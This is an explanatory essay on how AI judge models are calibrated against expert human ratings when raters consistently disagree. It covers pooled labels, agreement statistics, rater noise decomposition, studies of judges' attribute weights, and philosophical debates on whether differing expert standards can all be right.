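# What an AI judge should predict when expert raters consistently disagree: a shared standard or each rater's own verdicts

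## How AI judges are built from human ratings, and where the question arises

A judge model, or judge, is an AI system that scores or compares pieces of work, such as chatbot replies, legal memos, translations or product ideas, in place of human raters. It usually returns a number on a fixed scale, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates. Nearly all current judges are large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind chatbots, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

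The use of AI judges has spread fast. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that used human raters.

An AI judge's standard for good work ultimately comes from people. This becomes a problem when qualified, careful and individually consistent raters give the same work different scores, because the judge's score cannot match all of theirs. It could match one standard that holds for every rater or the verdict of one particular rater, and these may be different scores.

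### Where a judge gets its standard

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function, in essence R = P_θ(X, C), where X is the work under evaluation and R is the result. C is the context, meaning everything else the model reads before it answers, such as instructions, criteria and examples. θ is the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Under this definition, a scoring standard can enter the judge only through C or θ.

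The easiest way is to put a rubric, the written criteria and score levels, into C. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) collected 20 datasets of human ratings and gave 11 models the raters' original instructions, where available, plus a line telling the models to answer with one of the allowed scores and no explanation.

But a rubric leaves much open to interpretation. If a high score requires work that is "surprising", a human rater judges what counts as surprising from experience, while a model's interpretation depends on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters θ. Scored examples narrow the range of interpretations. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, tests its judges with minimal instructions, with detailed instructions and with four examples, all without changing their parameters. An example shows where a particular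 rater drew the line between a 2 and a 3, which wording alone rarely does, so it matters who that rater was.

Developers can also change θ itself by training a model further on recorded verdicts, often a preference dataset, which contains pairs of answers with the better one marked. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls the result a fine-tuned judge and reports that the training made judgments more robust in most cases. However, the individual verdicts are no longer visible in the trained parameters, so later users have a hard time telling whose standard the judge learned.

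### What people use judges for

The most familiar use of AI judges is to rank AI systems. In *LexRubric* (2026), a collection of open-ended legal tasks, one model scores the answers of 18 others. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that decide which of a chatbot's outputs to allow or suppress, and judges that estimate what share of the outputs is toxic.

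AI judges are also used to train other models. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, include reward modeling, in which another model learns to maximize the judge's scores. A large model can also rank answers to produce preference data for a smaller one, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) already described as usual practice. Sometimes a judge only advises, for example when a company has generated hundreds of product ideas and someone has to choose which to fund.

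The same error causes different problems in each of these uses. A judge that scores everything one point too low still ranks 18 systems correctly, but a filter that applies a fixed cut-off to its scores will block work that should have passed. In training, the next model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, so it can keep reflecting a peculiar standard after the judge is no longer used.

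### The usual check

Careful developers compare an AI judge with human raters before relying on it. In the standard procedure, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, several people score each item in a sample, and the judge scores the same items. The evaluators then combine the human scores for each item into a pooled label, which the field calls a "gold label". The judge passes if it agrees with the pooled labels often enough.

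Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' survey that used an AI judge, only 254 (about 37%) explicitly compared it with human judgments.

Those who do check merge the scores in different ways. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) takes a majority vote among three students, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) takes the median of three annotators. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if both of its expert raters flagged it independently. The choice of rule matters. Under the last rule, if one rater flags everything the other does and more, the merged verdicts are the same as the more lenient rater's.

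*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of a good result for an AI judge. Five experts labeled a sample of 135 examples from the benchmark. On a five-level score for structure, the judge matched the experts' pooled label exactly 66.7% of the time and came within one level 98.5% of the time. Its agreement with the pooled label, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.84. For pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The judge therefore differed from the experts about as much as they differed among themselves, which the paper treats as support for using the judge at scale.

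Some studies also look at raters individually. *LexRubric* compares the judge with each of three legal experts separately and averages only the resulting agreement figures (79% agreement, kappa 0.589). Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single human rater agrees with the pooled label, as a ceiling on what to expect from a judge. This ceiling was a kappa of 0.88 on one dialogue dataset but only 0.27 on one set of safety ratings, where a typical rater would make a poor judge by the field's own test.

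The human scores can also determine which model is used as the judge. For *PLawBench* (2026), another legal benchmark, three human experts graded each response in a pilot sample, and the developers chose the candidate model whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores. A different panel of experts might have led them to choose a different model. On a larger scale, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judges on 1,994 samples, each rated by three expert annotators.

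### The assumption behind the pooled label

Merging scores makes sense on a particular picture of where disagreement comes from. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, writes the picture down as a statistical model:

Y_ij = μ + τ_i + ε_ij

Y_ij is the score that rater j gives item i. It is the sum of an overall average μ, the amount τ_i by which item i is better or worse than average, and a random error ε_ij that averages zero. So each item has one correct score, μ + τ_i, and raters miss it by chance.

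If raters disagree only because each makes random errors in applying a shared standard, pooling their scores is the right approach. When the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the mean of n raters' scores has an error variance of σ²/n. Averaging three raters' scores cuts the typical error by a factor of about 1.7, and averaging a hundred would cut it by 10, so paying for more raters can fix the problem.

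This picture is roughly accurate for some tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, three students checked models' answers against known correct answers. When two of them marked an answer right and the third marked it wrong, the most likely explanation is that someone made a mistake, so using the majority vote is reasonable.

The model has no term for the rater, so it can't represent someone who always marks a point lower than colleagues do, or who cares about feasibility where they care about novelty. These differences have to go into ε_ij, where they are treated as chance. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar objection to the standard procedure, which they say is well motivated when each item has a single correct rating but is often used when that condition fails.

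Good agreement after pooling does not show that raters share a standard and differ only by mistake. In *Framing the Narrative*, pairs of human annotators correlated at 0.77 on average, while the median of the three humans correlated with the median of three AI judges at 0.85. Pooling could produce this improvement by cancelling mistakes, or by cancelling personal standards that lean in different directions.

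### Krippendorff's alpha

To find out how far raters agree in the first place, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. One attraction is that it copes with more than two raters, which is a reason *Tiny Moves* gives for choosing it. It also handles missing scores and several types of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between scores that different raters gave to the same item. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average difference there would be if the scores were unrelated to the items. For numerical scales, both averages use squared differences. Alpha is 1 if the raters agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than that.

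Suppose two raters score four ideas on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C | Idea D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lenient rater | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both raters order the ideas the same way, with C and D above A and B, and the correlation between their scores is 1. But their scores differ by one point on every idea, so the observed disagreement is 1² = 1.

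The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the eight scores (two 2s, four 3s and two 4s). Of the 28 pairs, eight are equal, sixteen differ by one point, and four differ by two points, which counts as 4 after squaring. The total is 16 + 16 = 32, and the average is 32/28, or about 1.14. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/1.14 = 0.125. Under the guidelines that Hughes reprints, anything up to 0.2 is "slight" agreement. If the scores are treated as labels, so that all differences count equally, alpha drops to −0.4.

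Alpha depends on the ideas as well as on the raters. With the same one-point gap between the two raters, alpha rises to 0.71 if the ideas vary more in quality, so that the strict rater gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and the lenient one 2, 3, 4, 5. It falls to −0.75 if the ideas are so alike that the strict rater gives four 2s and the lenient one four 3s.

Krippendorff designed alpha to measure how far one can trust data from several observers, so it should fall when two raters' scores differ by a constant one point. That gap does real harm if the scores are combined in one file without the raters' names. But a low alpha does not prove that the raters were guessing. Two raters who scored at random could also produce an alpha near 0.125, so alpha alone cannot distinguish random scoring from a constant gap.

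### One idea, scored 2 and 4

A case from *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty clearly. An AI system proposed an electronic medical records product that would use a patented method for customizing user interfaces. The product would adapt its screens to each user's role, since doctors, nurses and other staff have different permissions.

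One expert rated the idea's innovativeness 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rubric, a 2 means a "known use case of similar technology, but not yet fully explored", and a 4 is for ideas that are "surprising and novel". The expert thought that adapting medical-record software to roles was a plausible step, but one that people in healthcare IT already know.

Two AI judges scored the same idea with the same rubric. Both saw examples of past scores, all for ideas from other patents, so neither could copy the answer from them. The only planned difference was whose scores they saw. The first, a personalized judge, saw only scores from the expert it had to predict. It gave the idea a 2 and called it "a known use case in healthcare IT". The second, an aggregate judge, saw scores from several other experts. It gave the idea a 4 and called it "a plausible but not obvious extension of the patent".

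The two judges gave similar explanations. Both saw an existing technology moving into a field where it made sense, but they disagreed about how novel that was. The rubric does little to resolve this, and its description of a 3, "a use case I hadn't thought of", even makes disagreement more likely, since whether an idea fits depends on who is reading it. A specialist in hospital software and a specialist in user interfaces could both apply that wording correctly and give different scores.

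It is unclear which judge was right. The first one matched the expert, but this shows only that it had learned the expert's way of scoring, and the expert may be too strict. The 4 is a model's extrapolation from how other people scored other ideas, and Hirota and colleagues suspect that it reflects a permissive standard "that no individual evaluator necessarily holds".

The result of the usual check would depend on who is on the panel, even with the same idea and rubric. If two colleagues who would score the idea 4 joined the panel, the median would be 4 and the personalized judge would be counted as wrong. If the two new colleagues would score it 2 instead, the aggregate judge would be counted as wrong.

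## Telling systematic disagreement from random error

The expert who gave the medical-records idea a 2 may consistently give such ideas similar scores, or may have been tired that afternoon and would give it a 4 next week. An AI judge can learn a consistent habit from the expert's other scores, but it could match a score caused by tiredness only by chance. So before choosing whose standard the judge should match, it helps to know how much of a rater's score comes from a stable standard.

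### The parts of a score

A fuller version of the statistical model behind pooling splits its random error, ε_ij, into three parts:

Y_ijt = μ + τ_i + s_j + p_ij + o_ijt

Y_ijt, the score that rater j gives item i on occasion t, is the sum of four parts. The first is the item's shared value, μ + τ_i, which is the average score it would get from many raters on many occasions. The second is the rater's severity, s_j, which is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. The third is the rater's stable reaction to this particular item, p_ij, which severity does not explain and which would persist if the rater scored the item again a week later. The fourth is occasion noise, o_ijt. Across ratings, s_j, p_ij and o_ijt each average zero.

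Suppose the average idea scores 3.0 and the medical-records idea is half a point better than average. The expert's 2 could then break down as

3.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.0

for a fairly strict rater (−0.8) who is particularly unimpressed by hospital software (−0.5) and was slightly grumpy that day (−0.2). It could equally be 3.0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 − 1.5, from a rater with no peculiarities who was having a very bad day. One score cannot separate these explanations.

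Systematic disagreement consists of s_j and p_ij. A rater's individual standard gives a score of μ + τ_i + s_j + p_ij, and the rater's actual score also includes o_ijt. The shared value is now only an average, not a correct score, and it changes if a different population of raters does the scoring.

*Noise*, the 2021 book by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, separates the same parts using the example of two magistrates who sentence the same ten defendants. One magistrate may be harsher on average, which is called level noise. Either may also sentence differently when tired or rushed, which is occasion noise. The two will also rank the ten cases differently, because someone who is tough in general may go easy on certain offences. This is pattern noise, which is often the largest of the three, according to the book.

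Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula for putting these together:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the standard deviation of s_j. In the book's scheme, pattern noise includes both the stable reactions p_ij and occasion noise, so the total noise variance is V_s + V_p + V_o, where the terms are the variances of s_j, p_ij and occasion noise.

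This grouping is awkward here because it combines predictable and unpredictable variation. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, separate the two with an example. A doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, a scan of the heart's blood vessels. This habit is stable pattern noise. It is occasion noise when the same doctor, running late, tells the last patient of the day that it is just a strained muscle. Anyone who knew the doctor could predict the next farmer's referral, though the habit may still be bad medicine.

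The word "noise" can also mislead, because variability can be noise in Kahneman's sense without being random. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he told Nesterak that noise means unwanted variability, mainly in organizations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody should want film reviewers to be identical. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony attributes about three quarters of a typical performance rating to noise, but that figure includes the effects of generous raters and personal reactions to the employee. Someone who knew who the rater was could predict some of that noise.

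Researchers need repeated scores from the same rater for the same item to separate stable reactions from occasion noise, but AI datasets rarely include them. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured level and pattern noise in labels of whether everyday statements are plausible in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. They found that labeling noise could shift estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. But their framework allows each annotator at most one label per statement, so it cannot isolate occasion noise.

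Kejriwal and colleagues also had trouble measuring pattern noise, and neither measure they tried equals V_p. The first, the standard deviation of the statements' average labels, picks up differences between the statements, so if 60 of 100 statements are plausible, it is 0.49 even when everyone agrees. They replaced it with a measure of how much the spread of labels varies from one statement to the next. This is zero under perfect agreement, as they wanted, but it is also zero if the annotators split evenly on every statement.

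### Four sources of stable difference

**Severity** is the simplest source of systematic disagreement, and it was the only difference between the strict and lenient raters who scored ideas A to D. AI judges also differ in severity. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, a gap that persisted across samples.

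A rater's low average does not always mean high standards. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats a rater's overall level as ambiguous, because one person may really find most voices less attractive while another just avoids the top of the scale. Statistical models can adjust for a constant gap between raters in either case, but they can't identify its cause.

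**Weighting** is how much each criterion counts in the overall verdict. Suppose two raters agree about the novelty and feasibility of two ideas, but one gives novelty 70% of the weight and the other gives feasibility 70%.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Score with 70% on novelty | Score with 70% on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea X | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Idea Y | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Each rater's scores average 3.5, so neither is stricter, but they rank the ideas in opposite orders. In the formula, this difference appears as stable reactions of +0.6 and −0.6. More generally, if rater j's score for item i is a weighted sum Σ_k w_jk a_ik, where a_ik is how much of quality k the item has, then it differs from the average rater's score by Σ_k (w_jk − w̄_k) a_ik. The average of this difference over all items is the rater's severity, and the rest is p_ij.

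The weights a judge applies can also change from one scoring to the next. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies judges that have to balance several people's interests, traces part of their inconsistency to this drift in implicit weights. A difference in weighting is therefore systematic only if it recurs across scorings.

**Perception** covers disagreement about whether the work has a given quality. Two raters may give accuracy the same weight, but one thinks a memo is accurate and the other knows that a case it cites was overturned. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that an annotator from the community a post is about may know more of its context than the others. That annotator's label will be far from the average, but the average may be wrong. Unlike a difference in weighting, this kind of disagreement sometimes ends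 when someone supplies the missing fact.

**Different readings of an incomplete rubric** arise when the instructions don't cover a case and each rater settles it consistently. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labelers who could all see what was in a picture of a bird but disagreed about whether the picture counts as a "bird". *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found that bar examiners in Thailand split in a similar way over correct answers that left out the decisive statute.

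A rubric can also omit its purpose. In another experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less likely to say that a rule had been violated, for example that an outfit broke a dress code, than to say that the relevant features were present. Raters who make different guesses about how their scores will be used may therefore score the same facts differently.

It is hard to tell these sources of disagreement apart using only overall scores. Differences in weighting, perception and reading of the rubric all end up in p_ij, and if a point the rubric doesn't cover comes up in every item, its effect will look just like severity. To find out which source is causing the disagreement, researchers have to ask raters about the separate qualities as well as the overall verdict.

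### Agreeing on the qualities but not on the winner

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected this kind of data, mostly from AI judges. They took 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, with both responses in a pair answering the same query. Twenty-one judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, chose the better response in each pair and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, verbosity and factual accuracy.

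Language models sometimes favour a response because of its position in the prompt. To control for this, Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question separately with the two responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls, and kept an answer only if the model chose the same response both times. They left two small models out of the main analysis because these chose the second response about 80% of the time.

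When two of the remaining 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, where coin flips would give 50%. For one pair of home-workout plans, eight judges preferred response A and eleven preferred B, but all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer about insight rated A more insightful. Cao and colleagues call this pattern "hidden consensus".

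Two judges could agree on every attribute and still choose different winners. This happened in 14.5% of the cases where both had stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them.

Weighting is an obvious candidate for the rest. To measure it, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

Pr(judge j prefers A) ≈ σ(b_j + w_j · d_j)

Here d_j lists the judge's 87 attribute comparisons, each +1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if there was no stable answer. The weights w_j measure how strongly each comparison predicts the judge's choice, b_j is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The weights describe the judge's behaviour and don't show how the model reaches its verdict internally.

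The researchers then checked whether each judge's weights were stable by comparing weights fitted to separate halves of the data. The corrected reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986 for every judge, where 1 would be perfect. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Estimation error can't explain a gap that large, because in simulations where all 19 judges had identical true weights, the fitted weights still correlated at 0.944.

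The weights might also have differed only because each judge's regression used that judge's own attribute comparisons. To check this, Cao and colleagues refitted all the regressions with one common set of comparisons, the majority answer on each attribute. The correlation between judges fell slightly, to 0.575, and the regressions predicted the judges' choices about as well as before (82.0% against 82.2%). Some of the fitted priorities are odd. Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness, and Gemma-4-31B puts instruction adherence above correctness.

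If weighting causes disagreement, changing the weights should reduce it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from each source's reference labels, which record human preferences, AI preferences or a benchmark's own answers. On held-out data, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of this gain comes from one benchmark where style reveals the answer. On the other 16 sources, the gain was 3.99 points.

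Reweighting needs few labels. With 256 labeled pairs per source, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges where the researchers compared the two methods. But with all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three of the four, probably because a single set of weights can't capture trade-offs that depend on the query. Writing the six most important attributes into a rubric also helped, but it did not let the researchers control the weights. For one model, the rubric raised accuracy but moved the fitted weights further from the target.

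So weighting matters, and a judge can have stable weights of its own. The claim that judges see the same qualities is weaker than the 85.9% figure suggests.

The figure covers only comparisons on which both judges gave stable answers. When the judges chose different winners, these made up 22% of the possible comparisons. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way, because the judges gave them in only one order. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading for the attributes too, the advantage vanished, with 76.5% agreement on attributes and 76.7% on winners. Judges often disagree about whether two responses differ on an attribute at all, and counting "no clear difference" as a separate answer reversed the advantage, with an average kappa of 0.425 for attributes and 0.491 for winners.

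The average also hides large differences between attributes. The figures below are for judges that chose different winners, with all 21 judges included.

| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Judges agree much more about which response is longer (96.2% among the 19 main judges) than about which one is correct, and correctness is among the attributes with the largest weights. When two judges disagree about which response is correct, they differ in perception, so changing the weights can't resolve the disagreement, but there may be a correct answer.

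Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with another judge's while keeping the weights, and the regressions' accuracy in predicting the judge's choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. When they replaced the weights and kept the comparisons, accuracy fell only to 79.9%. They warn against using these results to rank the causes of disagreement, because the two replacements are not equally drastic, but the results give little reason to think that perception is a minor source.

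The evidence for human raters is limited. Seven people compared 23 pairs of responses, 21 of which Cao and colleagues had chosen because the AI judges disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed on the winner in 57.6% of comparisons and on the attributes in 92.8%. This looks like the same pattern, but each pair came with only two or three attribute questions, and the researchers had curated the cases so that the differences between responses were easy to inspect. The raters also gave their overall verdict first, which may have influenced their later answers. On the two control pairs, agreement was 100% on the winner and 84.7% on the attributes, the opposite of the main finding. The study shows that people can agree on qualities and disagree on the winner, but not how often they do. The researchers did not fit weights for the human raters, and 23 pairs would be far too few to fit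 87 weights.

### Testing whether a rater is consistent

Differences of opinion among raters are easy to mistake for carelessness, because in ordinary data both appear as low agreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

The formula for scores shows why. Suppose all raters have the same variances, and each scores every item once. The expected correlation between two raters is

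r_between = V_τ / (V_τ + V_p + V_o)

If one rater scores all the items twice, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is

r_self = (V_τ + V_p) / (V_τ + V_p + V_o)

Severity drops out because a correlation ignores constant gaps. In r_between, the stable reactions and the occasion noise appear only as a sum, so a panel can trade one for the other without changing the result. Take two imaginary panels:

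| Panel | V_τ | V_p | V_o | r_between | r_self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady raters with different standards | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Erratic raters with one standard | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Agreement between raters is equally poor in both panels. A judge that knew who was scoring could in principle predict every score from the steady raters, but for the erratic raters it could do no better than learn the shared value. Krippendorff's alpha can't distinguish the two panels either, and it is also affected by differences in severity. Raters who agree closely with each other must, however, be fairly consistent themselves, because under this model r_self is never below r_between.

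**Repeated scoring** is the most direct test. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* had people rate the same faces twice. For gender, the ratings correlated at 0.87 within a rater and 0.79 between raters. For dominance, they correlated at 0.62 within a rater and 0.37 between raters. Putting these averages into the two formulas gives a rough breakdown of the variation in each kind of rating, leaving severity aside:

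| Rating | Shared value | Stable individual reaction | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 37% | 25% | 38% |

So agreement on dominance is low partly because people have their own lasting ideas of what a dominant face looks like, and partly because they often contradict themselves.

Studies of taste often estimate all the parts at once. The model in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* has separate terms for the person, the image, the combination of the two, and the first or second viewing. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* uses a similar design with two sessions. A quick way to estimate the occasion noise variance, V_o, without special software is to take half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores. This works as long as the rater's standard hasn't shifted in between.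 If a rater changes half the scores by one point and repeats the rest, V_o is 0.25, which is a standard deviation of half a point.

Consistency can vary a lot within one panel. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.49 but ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. Excluding differences in raters' overall levels, between 59% and 75% of the stable variation in liking was specific to individual raters, depending on the style of voice. Yet the ratings of the person at −0.13 showed no sign of a stable taste to predict. A developer can't tell from a panel average which raters are worth modelling separately.

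Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that asked surgeons about the same 19 test cases on different occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. Agreement among the surgeons exceeded 90% on only five cases. Some of their disagreement must have been occasion noise, since the same surgeons changed their own verdicts.

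AI judges also need to be tested by having them score the same items more than once. A fixed formula always gives the same result for the same input, but many language models don't, so Sibony and Sunstein's description of algorithms as "noise-free" doesn't apply to them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts when it judged the same items again, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. In *MÖVE*, three judges scored the same outputs, and the researchers repeated the scoring ten times. The typical standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 for repeated scores from one judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the measure. Most of the disagreement between those judges was therefore systematic.

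People who rate the same item twice may recognize it and repeat the score they remember, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap between the ratings helps, but their standards may change in the meantime.

**Split-half reliability** measures a rater's consistency without repeating items. Researchers divide the rater's scores into two halves, estimate severity or weights from each half, and compare the results. Cao and colleagues tested their judges this way. Because each estimate used only half the data, they corrected the correlation r between halves with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which raised the lowest value from 0.837 to 0.911.

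Split-half results depend heavily on the amount of data. For the same judges within single sources, where they had between 617 and 4,481 pairs each, the equivalent split-half figures for the weights ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. An expert who has scored 50 items could have perfectly steady weights and still fail such a test, so a human study would need far fewer attributes or far more scores.

The meaning of a reliability figure also depends on what the researchers split. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* divided people into two random groups and compared the groups' average beauty ratings of the same images. The averages correlated at 0.976, although individuals' ratings correlated with other people's at only about 0.40. Both figures can hold because, if any two raters' ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n raters correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is 0.976 when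 r = 0.40 and n = 60. Large groups give stable averages whether their members are steady or erratic, so the 0.976 shows that the pooled label is reliable but not whether any one rater is.

Predicting held-out scores is the test closest to what a judge has to do. Researchers learn a rule from some of a rater's scores and use it to predict that rater's scores for new items. They then need to compare the rule with two baselines. If it predicts only as well as the other raters' average, it reflects the shared value. If it predicts only as well as that average plus a constant, it reflects severity. If it does better than both, part of p_ij is predictable. Fleisig and colleagues cite results of this kind even for question answering, where models tailored to individual annotators performed better. Hirota and colleagues' personalized judge is a version of the same test.

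Occasion noise limits how accurately a judge can predict an individual rater's scores. Even a perfect model of the rater's standard would correlate with those scores at only √r_self, which for the dominance ratings is √0.62, or about 0.79. A judge that reached this correlation could not predict the rater's scores any better.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The rater may be erratic, or may follow a consistent rule that the model was too simple to capture or had too few examples to learn. Having the rater score the same items twice can distinguish these explanations. If the two sets of scores nearly match but the model predicts them badly, the problem is the model or its data.

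## Whether experts with different standards can all be right

Suppose the expert who gave the medical-records idea a 2 would give it a 2 again next week, and a colleague who gave it a 4 is just as steady. Neither score is a slip. It is still natural to think that one of the two must be wrong, and that a good judge would side with the other. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The experts are answering the same question.
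2. The question has one correct answer.
3. So when their answers conflict, at least one expert is mistaken.
4. So a judge should aim at the correct answer, whichever expert gave it.

If experts who disagree are answering the same question, and it has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. But they may be answering different questions, or the question may not have a single correct answer. Even when both conditions hold, a developer can't work out which of the two scores to train the judge on just from knowing that a correct answer exists.

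### Whether the experts mean the same thing

Two experts who argue about whether an idea is "promising" may be using the word differently. An investor may mean that the product would repay the money put into it, while an engineer may mean that a team could build it. If the investor says the idea isn't promising and the engineer says it is, both can be right.

Philosophers call this a merely verbal dispute. The parties think they are arguing about the idea, but a disagreement about language is really causing the dispute, according to Cohnitz and Marques in *Disagreements*. An obvious test is to drop the disputed word. If the investor and the engineer give the same answers about repayment and about buildability, they have nothing left to argue about. But the test can fail. Cohnitz and Marques discuss an argument by Jenkins that people sometimes lack the neutral vocabulary they need, and that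 an irrational disputant may refuse to use it.

When a dispute is merely verbal, developers can ask for two separate scores and train the judge on both, because an average of the investor's and the engineer's scores would not measure what either of them was assessing.

A rubric can cause the same problem. The innovativeness rubric includes the phrase "a use case I hadn't thought of," where "I" refers to whoever is scoring. Two specialists can therefore give different answers about whether an idea fits that description without contradicting each other, and there is no common correct score for the judge to find.

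Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives a reason not to explain all differences in standards this way, by saying that "innovative" just means "innovative by my standards". He calls this kind of view indexical relativism. Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, but changes their mind after looking at paintings on Tuesday. On Wednesday they will say that Monday's belief was false. But it is still true that they preferred Matisse on Monday, so the belief can't have been merely about their preference.

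An expert rater who gives an idea a 4 and then learns that hospitals have used such software for years will call the 4 a mistake, not a correct report of how things looked at the time. So a difference in standards does not by itself show that two experts only seem to disagree, and which of them is right is still an open question.

### Whether the evidence allows only one reasonable answer

The question "Will this product be profitable within five years?" has one correct answer, though nobody knows it yet. Two experts could give different answers and both be reasonable, but they couldn't both be right. Much of the philosophical debate is about being reasonable rather than being right.

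Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude towards a given claim. Roger White defended it in an influential 2005 paper. Permissivism is the opposing view that, in at least some cases, people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes a case that makes permissivism look plausible. Two doctors examine the same patient, read the same literature and discuss the case thoroughly. Only two theories could explain the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, while theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and is 65% confident in A, the other cares more about fit and is 65% confident in B, and neither seems to have done anything wrong.

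Christensen nevertheless thinks this tolerant attitude is unstable. If theory A calls for an excruciating treatment, the first doctor would have to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's view equally well, which seems wrong. Christensen also argues that if the colleague's way of weighing evidence is just as accurate in general, the first doctor has no reason to expect to be the accurate one this time. If it is less accurate, it is hard to see why it should count as equally rational.

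Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism in *Permission to Believe*. If uniqueness were true, there would be an exact number of black ravens that someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Perhaps 27 would be too few and 28 enough. General principles of good reasoning don't seem precise enough to fix such a number. They also don't seem precise enough to set the line between a 3 and a 4 on a scale for innovativeness.

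A defender of uniqueness can reply that people who disagree rarely have the same evidence. Schoenfield accepts this for some cases but not all. Paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have read the same papers, and it would be absurd to attribute their dispute to small differences in what they know about everyday life. The reply is more convincing for raters of business ideas. A specialist who has seen a dozen similar products has relevant evidence that colleagues lack, and those colleagues should often change their scores when they hear it.

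On Schoenfield's account, rational people can differ because they have different epistemic standards, which are rules for getting from evidence to beliefs. Each person also thinks their own rule is a good guide to the truth. These standards may differ in how they balance William James's two aims of belief, believing truths and avoiding errors, which Horowitz discusses in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*. Someone who gives more weight to believing truths will draw stronger conclusions from the same evidence. If more than one balance is rational, that seems to support permissivism.

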